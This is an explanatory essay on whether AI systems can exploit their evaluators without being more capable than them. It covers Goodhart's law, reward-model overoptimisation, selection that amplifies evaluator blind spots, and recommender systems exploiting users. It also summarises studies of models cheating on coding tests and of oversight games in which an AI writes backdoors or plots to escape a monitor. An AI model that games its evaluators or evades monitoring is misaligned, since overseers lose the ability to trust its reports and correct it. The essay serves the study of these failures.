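# Whether AI systems can exploit their evaluators without being more capable than them

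## Evaluators, proxy measures and the assumed capability gap

Many AI systems learn partly from approval. A user clicks, a paid rater picks the better of two answers, or another model assigns a score, and developers adjust the system to earn more approval. Approval is easier to collect than what developers want, such as a correct answer or an accurate summary. Evaluator exploitation occurs when a system gains approval through its evaluator's mistakes, without a matching gain in what the evaluator is meant to measure. Writers on AI risk have often treated this as a problem that arises once systems become more capable than the people who check them, but whether it can arise earlier is disputed.

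The *policy* is the AI system under training or selection, viewed as a rule that produces outputs. The *evaluator* judges those outputs and may be a user, a paid rater, a reward model or another language model (a *model judge*). The *overseer* is the person or institution responsible for the system, who chooses the evaluator and can repair or replace it. The *proxy* is the measured quantity that stands in for what the overseer wants, such as clicks, ratings or a judge's score.

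*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines R as the true quality of an output and R̂ as the evaluator's score for it. Averaging each over all the policy's outputs gives J, the policy's real performance, and Ĵ, its measured performance. The clearest sign of an exploit is Ĵ rising while J falls, though an exploit may also raise Ĵ and leave J unchanged. Nobody can observe R directly, so researchers substitute a *gold label*, a trusted record of whether an output is correct, which they hide from both the policy and the judge. In Wahi's example from a production system, a revised prompt raised the share of the system's explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

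### How approval shapes a system

Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that preference here takes the place of correctness, since there is no right answer to which of two poems about a goldfish is better, as there is to who is president. Developers assume that raters' choices in a controlled setting match what users will want later, so ratings are already a proxy before any model learns from them.

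People cannot rate every output of a long training run, so developers fit a *reward model* to the ratings they have. A reward model is a language model modified to give each answer a single score. The standard version models the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

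In reinforcement learning, the policy produces several answers, the evaluator scores each, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against model judges this way, using eight answers per problem and counting each answer's score relative to the average of the eight. The score is the only measure of an answer's quality that the update uses, so a high-scoring wrong answer is reinforced as strongly as a right answer with the same score. Many developers add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, but it applies to useful and harmful drift alike.

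Best-of-n selection does not change the model's parameters. The system draws n answers, the evaluator scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The original policy could have given any of these answers, but selection changes how likely users are to see each one. This shifts the distribution of answers by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of distance between distributions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used n as high as 60,000, for which the formula gives about 10.

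### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this version and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. *Goodhart's Curse*, an Arbital encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. Paying this way makes the number of lines an even worse measure of productivity than it was before.

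*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but can act only on a metric M. Garrabrant's earlier essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates each mechanism, mostly with examples from basketball.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only noise. If the measure M is the goal G plus random error, choosing the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky error. A scout who knows only players' heights will do better than chance but can still miss the best player. When G and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent advantage is error, on average. A higher M still means a higher G on average, so this kind of noise cannot by itself explain a decline in true quality.

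In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. Height usually helps in basketball, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. A reward model can fail in the same way. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, it may keep rewarding length past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues optimised against learned reward models, using a larger reward model in place of human judgment to measure true quality. They found that true quality first rose and then fell, and they attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

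In the *causal* variant, someone changes the metric without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without improving learning. The *adversarial* variant involves another party, such as aspiring professional basketball players who might lie about their height.

An imperfect proxy is not always harmful. Wahi points out that if an evaluator overrates every output by the same amount, the ranking of outputs is still correct and selection works as intended. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the effect of optimisation depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. Optimisation stays useful when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As the error's tail grows heavier by comparison, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

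### Whether the adversarial variant needs an adversary

Manheim and Garrabrant define adversarial Goodhart as a collapse caused by "an agent with different goals than the regulator". In one version, close to what social scientists call Campbell's law, the agent knows which metric the regulator will use and acts first. Suppose the metric is M = G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is some irrelevant feature. Selecting for high M also selects for high X, so if the agent has already favoured states in which both X and its own goal are high, the regulator's selection will serve the agent's goal too. In another version, the regulator offers an incentive and the agent games it, as in the (perhaps apocryphal) story of colonial India, where people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

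On this reading, the variant requires the agent to have a goal of its own and, in the first version, to know the metric. *Goodhart Taxonomy* presents it as the mechanism by which a superintelligent AI behaves well in training and turns on its makers once it has the power. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also describes adversaries who try to game the proxy. Gao and colleagues set the variant aside in their own experiments because they judged their models "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". This claim is about the models' absolute level of ability, not whether they were more capable than the reward model.

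*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which "an optimizer" exploits the difference between the proxy and the true objective. Its example is a language model that human feedback has made agreeable, so that it goes along with ambiguous requests when it should push back. The paper adds that "the training signal itself acts as the adversary". This account includes only a process that reinforces what raters liked, with no party pursuing a rival goal.

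The looser definition stretches the original one, since a training algorithm has no aims that conflict with the regulator's. But the label matters little, because a policy can end up in an evaluator's blind spots without any adversary. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the regressional and extremal effects require only selection pressure, and they count evolution, which has no goals, as one form of it. The essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objected that only the adversarial category refers to agents, where others have statistical definitions. Manheim answered that failures involving several agents are the same failures that arise with one, but caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

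A capable agent might nonetheless degrade the evaluation itself, which blind selection does not do. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a "Goodhart regime", in which the agent shifts its effort toward whatever a fixed evaluation covers, from a "Campbell regime", in which it makes the evaluation less effective by producing outputs that are harder to assess. Improving the evaluation helps in the Goodhart regime but may be self-defeating in the Campbell regime. The paper offers this as a conjecture.

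### The standard argument and its missing premise

The familiar worry about AI systems and their judges runs roughly as follows.

1. Overseers optimise a system on a proxy, the approval of some evaluator.
2. The evaluator makes mistakes, so some outputs win more approval than they deserve.
3. As AI improves, the system becomes more capable than its evaluator.
4. The system then finds outputs whose faults the evaluator cannot see.
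5. Optimisation makes such outputs common, and approval rises without the quality that the overseers wanted.

The capability gap enters the argument at step 3, as a sufficient condition for exploitation. People often also conclude that exploitation will not happen, or will not be serious, while the evaluator is more capable than the system. That conclusion requires an unstated premise between steps 3 and 4, that *only* a system more capable than its evaluator can find the evaluator's mistakes. The five steps do not support this premise. If some other process could find the mistakes, steps 1, 2 and 5 would still hold without step 3.

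Arbital's entry, a standard source for this line of thought, does not assume that the AI is more capable than its evaluator. It compares the AI to a genie without malice that looks for loopholes only because it seeks very high values of the proxy, where the proxy is unusually likely to be wrong. The entry expects the problem to worsen as the AI becomes more powerful, because a more powerful AI searches a larger space and finds smaller flaws. But this compares a weaker AI with a stronger one, not either of them with the evaluator, and a weak policy that draws a great many samples also searches widely.

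Other researchers do compare the policy's capability with the judge's. Wang quotes Kenton and colleagues (2026) as saying that exploitation of a model judge "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Wang calls this the gap account, as opposed to a judge account, in which exploitation depends on the judge's own quality. The quoted claim is about how severe exploitation gets, so it is weaker than the missing premise.

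In 2022, Gao and colleagues found a result that is awkward for the assumption that exploiting an evaluator depends on a capability gap. They optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model and expected the larger policy to overoptimise faster. Instead, true quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for both policies, and the reward model's score exceeded true quality by almost the same amount. That reward model had only 12 million parameters, so both policies were already far larger than it. But the results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters, which was larger than one policy and smaller than the other. The experiment compared only two policy sizes, and parameter count is a crude measure of capability.

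### Three meanings of "more capable"

How crude it is depends on which capability is meant. *General ability* is competence across many kinds of work, and researchers often use a model's size or its scores on broad benchmarks as a proxy for it. *Ability at the task* is how well a system does the particular job, measured for instance by its *solve accuracy*, the share of problems it solves correctly. *Ability to judge* is how well it tells good outputs from bad ones. One measure of this is the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as right. Another is the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

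Skill at a task and skill at judging it can differ in people. Plenty of readers who could not write a novel can recognise a bad one, and a skilled programmer reviewing code in a hurry may pass a bug that she would never have written. The two skills can differ in models as well, and neither has to match the model's size. One of Wang's judges, Qwen3-0.6B, had 0.39 times as many parameters as the policy it scored. It solved 58.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 61% for the policy. At judging that policy's answers, it reached an AUC of 0.702, slightly above the 0.677 of a different judge about two and a half times its size, though Wang computed no margin of error for the difference. The policy was therefore more capable than this judge if capability is measured by size, but about equal to it if capability is measured by solve accuracy.

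Wang measures the gap by subtracting the log-odds of the policy's solve accuracy from the log-odds of the judge's AUC. An AUC of 0.844 and an accuracy of 0.33 give a gap of 2.40 in the judge's favour. The measure is reasonable because it scores the judge and the policy each on its own task, but those tasks require different skills, so a judge with a large lead might still be poor at solving the problems.

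Researchers have to measure capability independently of whether exploitation occurs, whichever measure they use. If they treat a successful exploit as proof that the system was more capable than its evaluator, they make the capability gap necessary by definition, and no experiment could show that exploitation can happen without one.

### The three views

On one view, an AI system can exploit its evaluator without being more capable than it. A process that keeps whatever the evaluator approves will keep some of the evaluator's mistakes, and Wahi stresses that the optimiser does not have to represent or understand the weakness it amplifies. A rival view holds that the capability gap matters, because a judge that is more capable than the policy catches most of the exploits the policy can find, and exploitation becomes fast, deep or dangerous only as the policy overtakes the judge. Others doubt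 that overall ability is the right thing to compare. They look at local weaknesses, meaning failings in one domain or under conditions such as haste, which even a very able evaluator may have.

People disagree about whether selection alone can find an evaluator's mistakes or whether something in the system has to model the evaluator. They also disagree about whether the capability gap between a policy and a judge predicts the speed and depth of exploitation better than the judge's error rate does, either overall or on the outputs the policy tends to produce. People who agree on both points may still differ over whether exploitation without a gap lasts once overseers start repairing the evaluator, and how much damage it can do before then. The most informative case is a weak policy trained against a strong judge. If exploitation doesn't require a gap, the judge's approval should still rise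 faster than the quality of the outputs. If the gap is decisive, little exploitation should occur. If the judge's weakness on particular kinds of output matters most, the result should depend on whether the policy ever produces them.

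## The case that no capability gap is needed

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against addictive technology, made the best-known statement of this view. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, by Vendrov and Nixon, opens by quoting the Center's complaint that people wait for technology to surpass human capability and overlook "a much earlier point where technology exceeds human vulnerabilities". Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who speaks for the Center, developed the idea in an April 2019 talk, *Humane*, where he told his audience, "you don't have to overwhelm people's strengths. You just have to overwhelm their weaknesses." Axios (2019), in *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"*, reported this as a claim that machine learning had become very good at exploiting human weaknesses, even if AI could not match humans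 at their best.

Harris traces the idea to his childhood hobby of magic. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee later that year, he said that a magician can fool someone with a doctorate in astrophysics without knowing more than they do, as long as he knows their weaknesses. The Center for Humane Technology's *Technology is Downgrading Humanity*, a handout that accompanied the testimony, lists fear, outrage and vanity among these weaknesses and says technology has already overtaken them.

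The argument is that exploiting a person takes less ability than matching one, because a system needs only one reliable way to exploit a weakness but must do many things well to match a person's strengths. But Harris's magician still has an advantage, since he knows something about attention that his audience does not. Some of Harris's examples also involve capable people, such as the thousand engineers he describes in his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, who work against the self-control of anyone scrolling through an endless feed. YouTube's recommendation algorithm is a better example, because Harris says nobody at YouTube wanted it to promote flat-earth videos.

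*Misalignment Harms Can Be Caused by Low Intelligence Systems* (DialecticEel, 2022) states this view in its title. A commenter who agreed was "pretty confident" of being smarter than YouTube's recommender, but had also steered it towards useful videos. So greater ability may protect a user who knows what the system is doing.

### A recommender that knows its users' irrationalities

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give a more formal argument in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. They treat human behaviour as the product of people's values and the irrational ways they pursue them. A system that learns from behaviour alone cannot tell the two apart, so it may mistake a weakness for a value and then cater to it. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI system, however powerful or well informed, is more dangerous when it knows people's irrationalities than when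 it knows their values.

Their model is a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 random candidates and earns a point if the user watches to the end. Five numbers describe qualities of the video that the user might enjoy, such as genre and storyline, and five more describe its tricks, such as cliffhangers. Ten matching numbers describe the user's tastes and susceptibility to each trick. If Δ_R is the distance between the video's qualities and the user's tastes, and Δ_P is the distance between its tricks and the user's susceptibilities, the chance that the user finishes the video is exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_P²). The user's benefit from watching depends only on the match with their tastes and equals 10 − 100Δ_R², compared with zero for doing something else.

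Gorman and Armstrong compared recommenders that began with different knowledge and averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew both users' tastes and their susceptibilities to tricks got its video watched about 77% of the time, but gave users an average reward of about −2.4. Another, which always chose the video the user would like best, gave an average reward of about +3 but got only 46% of its videos watched. Of two others, one began with knowledge of only the tastes and the other of only the susceptibilities. They were equally successful at getting videos watched, because tastes and susceptibilities enter the formula for watching in the same way. But the one that knew the susceptibilities did more harm at first because, without knowing users' tastes, it could raise its score only by exploiting them.

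The most relevant case is the recommender that started with no information about the user. Its success rate was below 40% at first, but it learned from which videos the user finished, its only source of information, and moved towards the behaviour of the recommender that had full information. The model does not require the recommender to be more intelligent than the user.

However, the model does not establish the conclusion for every level of power. The recommenders have different information, but they all choose from the same number of videos and use the same method. Even the "ignorant" one has the formula that links tastes and tricks to viewing, and it estimates the user's traits by comparing the viewing record with a thousand imagined users. The losses also depend on the value Gorman and Armstrong assigned to the user's alternative activity. If that value were lower, the same videos could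 leave users better off, though still not as well off as the videos they would like best.

### Selection without a model of the evaluator

A more basic version of the argument does not require the policy to model the user either. A policy's outputs vary, and some share a *pattern*, such as a confident tone or a stock opening phrase. The evaluator accepts some patterns more often than others, including some found in wrong outputs. Training makes the accepted outputs more likely, so the next batch contains more of the favoured patterns, and the cycle repeats.

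Suppose a pattern makes up 1% of outputs, and the evaluator accepts it 90% of the time, compared with 45% for everything else. Each new batch has the same mix as the outputs the evaluator accepted from the last one. The ratio of the pattern to everything else starts at 1 to 99 and doubles every round, because the evaluator accepts the pattern twice as often.

| Rounds completed | Odds of the pattern | Share of outputs | Outputs accepted overall |
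|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 45% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% | 48% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% | 56% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% | 70% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% | 86% |

If every output with the pattern is wrong, approval nearly doubles while the policy gets worse. The calculation doesn't include a representation of the evaluator, a plan or a measure of anyone's intelligence.

Researchers have proved related results for models that train on their own outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that when a model is repeatedly retrained on the outputs people choose to keep, the average of whatever reward guides their choices rises and variation in that reward disappears. The reward may include people's biases as well as their considered judgments. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and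 colleagues, 2026) adds the effect of exposure to the outputs on what people like. When the model trains only on outputs that users selected, small initial biases grow until one output with an early advantage dominates. Mixing in enough reference data from elsewhere prevents this, and the model then reaches the same stable result from any starting point.

The example above makes exploitation look easier than it often is, because it treats all other outputs as one group with a fixed acceptance rate. In practice that group includes right answers, which a decent evaluator also favours. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse reinforcement learning as natural selection, in which an output's share grows if its reward is above average. In their basic model, the evaluator accepts all right outputs at one rate and all wrong outputs at another. The result depends on J, the first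 rate minus the second. Wrong outputs die out if J is positive, however noisy the evaluator is, and take over if J is negative. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

This is a serious limit on the no-gap view, since an evaluator can make many mistakes and still train a system towards right answers. But the conclusion assumes that all wrong outputs have the same chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that an evaluator accepts 80% of right answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of wrong answers with a certain pattern. Answers with the pattern start at 1% of outputs, and the other 99% are half right and half wrong. The evaluator accepts only about 12% of all wrong outputs at first, so J is strongly positive. Under the same selection rule, accuracy rises from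 just under 50% to 97% after three rounds, as the ordinary wrong answers disappear. But the ratio of patterned answers to right answers grows by an eighth each round, and after 34 rounds patterned answers make up more than half of all outputs.

Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall with reward models, though this example is far simpler. Because true quality can rise before it falls, an early improvement does not prove that an evaluator is safe to optimise against.

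Experiments support the distinction between scattered errors and errors that a policy can repeat. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and found that the structure of the errors mattered more than their rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes models trained on arithmetic with a deliberately flawed checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 0.6% when the word "python" triggered approval of wrong answers, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time earned too little extra reward for training to reinforce it. The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start of training and how much extra reward it earned, neither of which measures a gap in ability between the model and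 its checker.

### What takes the place of intelligence

An AI system can make many attempts against one evaluator. Suppose that a system solves a problem 5% of the time, and a fixed test accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the system keeps trying until an answer passes, nearly half of the accepted answers will be wrong. Further attempts bring the share of problems with an accepted answer close to 100%, but they don't reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes this as a ceiling that no amount of computing can lift. The system has learned nothing about the test and benefits from its errors only because it can try again.

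The policy also does not have to search for the evaluator's weaknesses during training, because the training algorithm combines the evaluator's verdicts on the policy's varied outputs. Suppose that raters accept confident answers 52% of the time and all other answers 50% of the time. Neither the raters nor a policy that saw only a few verdicts would notice such a small preference. But under the selection rule used above, confident answers would grow from 1% to 50% of outputs in 118 rounds. A weakness too small for either party to detect can still shape the policy, provided that it always favors the same kind of answer and nobody corrects it.

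The evaluator has to avoid any repeatable mistake that rewards some behavior more highly than good work, if the policy sometimes behaves that way. It doesn't have to be right every time, though people often say it does. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with correct rewards. The policy can't learn to exploit random mistakes like these because it can't reliably trigger them.

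That is still a hard standard to meet, because an average error rate does not show whether such a mistake exists. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compared a checker that accepted answers close to the right number on either side with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first, but its errors all pushed the model in the same direction, and it led to worse results.

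### Whether the training process is the capable party

Critics can reply that the gap still exists, but it is now between the evaluator and the process that trains the policy. Proponents of the no-gap view sometimes invite this reply. In his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Harris described YouTube as a "supercomputer pointed at your brain" and compared using it to playing chess against Garry Kasparov. Vendrov and Nixon call the optimisation behind recommender systems one of the most powerful processes in the world, with thousands of engineers and a significant fraction of global computing power. If the exploiter includes all of this, it is far more capable than the user, and recommenders are an example of a gap after all.

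Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "capable" means. The selection process in the worked example has only a record of what the evaluator accepted. It cannot solve a problem or tell a right answer from a wrong one. Evolution produced orchids that attract male wasps by resembling females, and it would be odd to call either the orchid or evolution more intelligent than a wasp. Calling the process more capable only because it found the weakness would make the claim that exploitation requires a capability gap true by definition.

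A better version of the objection measures the process by how much it searches, in attempts, rounds or computing power. Researchers can count these without knowing whether exploitation occurred. On this measure, a platform that tests videos on billions of people has an enormous advantage over any one of them. But the search needed can be small enough for a patient person to run with a spreadsheet. In the worked example, with 500 outputs per round, about five outputs in the first round would show the pattern, and more than half would after 3,500 verdicts.

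The presence of capable designers also does not mean that they did the exploiting. Gorman and Armstrong discuss a field experiment in which people sometimes clicked more because they could not find what they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would encourage this, even if its designers had intended to help. Gorman and Armstrong blame the designer rather than the algorithm, but the designer's mistake was to choose a poor proxy, which takes no special insight into users' weaknesses.

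However, this reply narrows the no-gap view to the claim that the *policy* need not be more capable than its evaluator. The policy and the training process together do have advantages over the evaluator, namely more attempts and a record of the evaluator's verdicts. Without these advantages, a policy of modest ability may keep the exploits it has learned, but it has no obvious way to find new ones. The no-gap view therefore applies most directly while training or selection continues, and less clearly to a finished system facing an unfamiliar evaluator.

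The policy's ability also matters, because training can only reinforce what the policy produces. In Rad and colleagues' model, an output that starts with zero probability can never appear. The limit is less strict for real neural networks, which generalise from one output to similar ones, but Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that a policy too weak to produce a trigger cannot exploit it. They report that Llama-3.1-8B mostly did not learn to cheat on coding tests, even after training on examples that included cheating, while Qwen models of similar size did. A more able policy can produce more kinds of output and so may exploit more of an evaluator's weaknesses. But the ability needed depends on how hard the trigger is to produce, and a single word such as "python" requires very little, however capable the judge is.

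## The case that a capability gap is what matters

A trigger such as "python" is easy to find as well as easy to exploit. Anyone who read a few of the approved answers in that experiment would have seen that the arithmetic was wrong and could have fixed the checker. People who think the capability gap is decisive can therefore accept that selection finds an evaluator's mistakes. They argue that these mistakes stay minor as long as the overseer can understand what the system produces, because she can read the outputs, work out why they score well and change the test.

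On this view, exploitation can become extensive, stay hidden and last only if the evaluator is less capable than the system it evaluates. Suppose a publisher commissions a translation from Finnish. An editor who reads Finnish might approve a bad page because she is tired and the English is elegant, but she can find the errors by checking the original, and she will know what to look for next time. An editor who knows no Finnish cannot find the errors however carefully she rereads the page, so the translator can take larger and larger liberties without her noticing.

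*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes *scalable oversight* as the problem of supervising AI systems whose capabilities may exceed people's ability to tell whether the outputs are correct. It reports that, in work by Kenton and colleagues, weaker language models could judge stronger ones in some conditions but not across very large gaps in capability.

The argument depends on the overseer using her ability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats oversight as understanding a process and exercising control over it. It distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, since an organisation may skip checks it could have made because of cost or negligence. An editor who reads Finnish but never checks a translation against the original is no better protected than a colleague who can't read Finnish. The gap view is therefore more convincing about which exploits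 an overseer could catch than about which ones she will catch.

### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, quantify the effect of a capability gap. They model oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the Guard. Each language model gets separate ratings for its skill in each role, on the Elo scale from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)). A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins about 9% of games.

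These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, which reflects people's preferences between models' answers. They acknowledge that some models may rate highly because people like their answers, not because they are more intelligent. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, rise with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as the game allows. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game.

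The four main games were closer to real oversight. In Mafia, one model secretly plays a killer among five villagers, who discuss their suspicions and vote. In Debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who cannot see the source text picks an answer. In Backdoor Code, a model alters a working program so that it passes the existing tests but fails on an input the model chose, and a reviewer looks for the flaw. In Wargames, which covers five simulated months, an AI at a fictional company plots to escape a monitor, while a third model narrates and decides who won.

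| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Chance of successful oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Helps both sides, villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Helps the judge on most question sets, hardly affects the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Helps the attacker more than the reviewer | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helps the monitor, hardly affects the escaping AI | 9.4% |

The percentages are for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, and Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best odds. Even so, 51.7% is little better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin in a single debate, and the rates fall further as the gap widens.

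This supports the gap view, but the 400-point figures are extrapolations. The models that Engels and colleagues tested spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so no pair of players had a 400-point gap. The results in Backdoor Code also do not fit the idea that more capable systems hide their tricks better. More capable attackers won more often because they produced more working backdoors, but each working backdoor was no more likely to get past a given reviewer than one written by a less capable model.

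### A gap of zero

The formula has no threshold at a rating gap of zero. Players with equal ratings at a game each win half the time, and a Guard with a 400-point lead still loses one game in eleven. Equal *general* ability does not guarantee even odds, because a game may favour one side. Engels and colleagues illustrate their theory with several invented settings. Applying their formula to a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability gives the Guard a win rate of 76% in one setting and 9% in another.

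Engels and colleagues do not analyse this case. They assume that the Houdini has more general ability than the Guard, because otherwise overseers would already have a trusted Guard stronger than the system. They therefore describe how oversight deteriorates as a gap grows, but do not test whether oversight can fail without one.

Repeated attempts can also offset an overseer's lead in skill. A Houdini rated 400 points below the Guard would win at least one of ten independent games 61% of the time. Defenders of the gap view can reasonably reply that a competent overseer who caught a system trying to escape would not give it nine more chances. This reply is weaker for training, because a wrong answer that a judge rejects looks like an ordinary mistake, while a failed escape is alarming. Training therefore continues, and the policy keeps making attempts.

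In all four games, the models played from instructions and were not trained against the Guard. The games therefore don't test the main claim of the no-gap view, that selection can find weaknesses on its own.

### More able agents and flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small reinforcement-learning agents on nine flawed proxy rewards and scored them on the true reward. The tasks were simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. To vary the agents' ability, they mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. Larger agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size.

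In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The aim was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake. Average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

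Greater ability did not always do harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Skilful flying happened to increase both rewards, so larger networks, which flew more skilfully, also earned more points by passing checkpoints.

The result supports the gap view only indirectly. Pan and colleagues varied the agent's ability, but the evaluator was a formula, which has no general ability to compare with the agent's. Their experiment shows that more capable agents can find exploits that weaker ones miss, but it could not test an agent against an equally capable evaluator. Anyone watching the traffic simulation would have noticed the parked cars, as the gap view would predict, but automatic monitoring was less reliable. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compared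 each agent with a trusted one, and every detector did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

Later studies of language models have produced mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found another threshold: visible cheating appeared only in models that could measurably predict what the evaluator would accept. This appeared in one environment, so it may not hold elsewhere.

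In coding tests, by contrast, more capable models exploited their evaluators less. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, and treated the difference as a measure of reward hacking. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The difference was smaller for stronger models but never zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that, among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less on programming problems. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, larger policies also exploited their reward less, but even the largest, with 32 billion parameters, had a hacking rate of 11.9% under an improved reward.

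A likely explanation is that greater ability lets a system find more exploits but also lets it earn the reward honestly, which leaves less to gain from cheating. If so, systems should cheat more on tasks that are hard for them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found this pattern for most of the five recent models it tested. *EvilGenie* could not rule out that more capable models cheat just as often but on harder problems.

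These findings count against a simple version of the gap view. The tests in *SpecBench* were the same for every model, so stronger models had a larger advantage over their evaluator, yet they cheated less. Defenders can answer that researchers only count the cheating they detect, and that the most capable models may cheat in ways that also pass the hidden tests. This is possible, and the gap view predicts such hidden exploitation. But a low rate of detected cheating cannot support the view if a high rate would also support it.

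The gap view also implies that a more capable judge is harder to fool. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the judge. The models picked the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. This does not refute the gap view, because size is a poor measure of skill at judging, but it means an overseer cannot count on a larger judge being safer.

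### Neglecting what the evaluation does not measure

Different parts of the model in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* support each view. In the model, an output has N qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a limited budget of effort, B, among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each. B also represents the agent's capability.

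Suppose a quality is worth w to the overseer, and the evaluation rewards it at rate r if it is measured. The number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, rather than the overseer's real aims. The agent gives a measured quality the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w. Unmeasured qualities get the lowest weights relative to their true worth. The paper proves that they therefore get less effort than in the best possible allocation, and that the output is worth less overall.

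For example, take two equally valuable qualities, only one of which the evaluation measures. Let w and r equal 1 and λ equal one half, and let each quality be the square root of the effort spent on it. Total value is highest when effort is split equally. The agent gives the measured quality a weight of 1 and the other a weight of one half, so it spends 80% of its effort on the first and 20% on the second. Compared with an equal split, this raises the measured quality by 26% but lowers the total value by 5%. An agent with a hundred times as much effort to spend would divide it in the same proportions.

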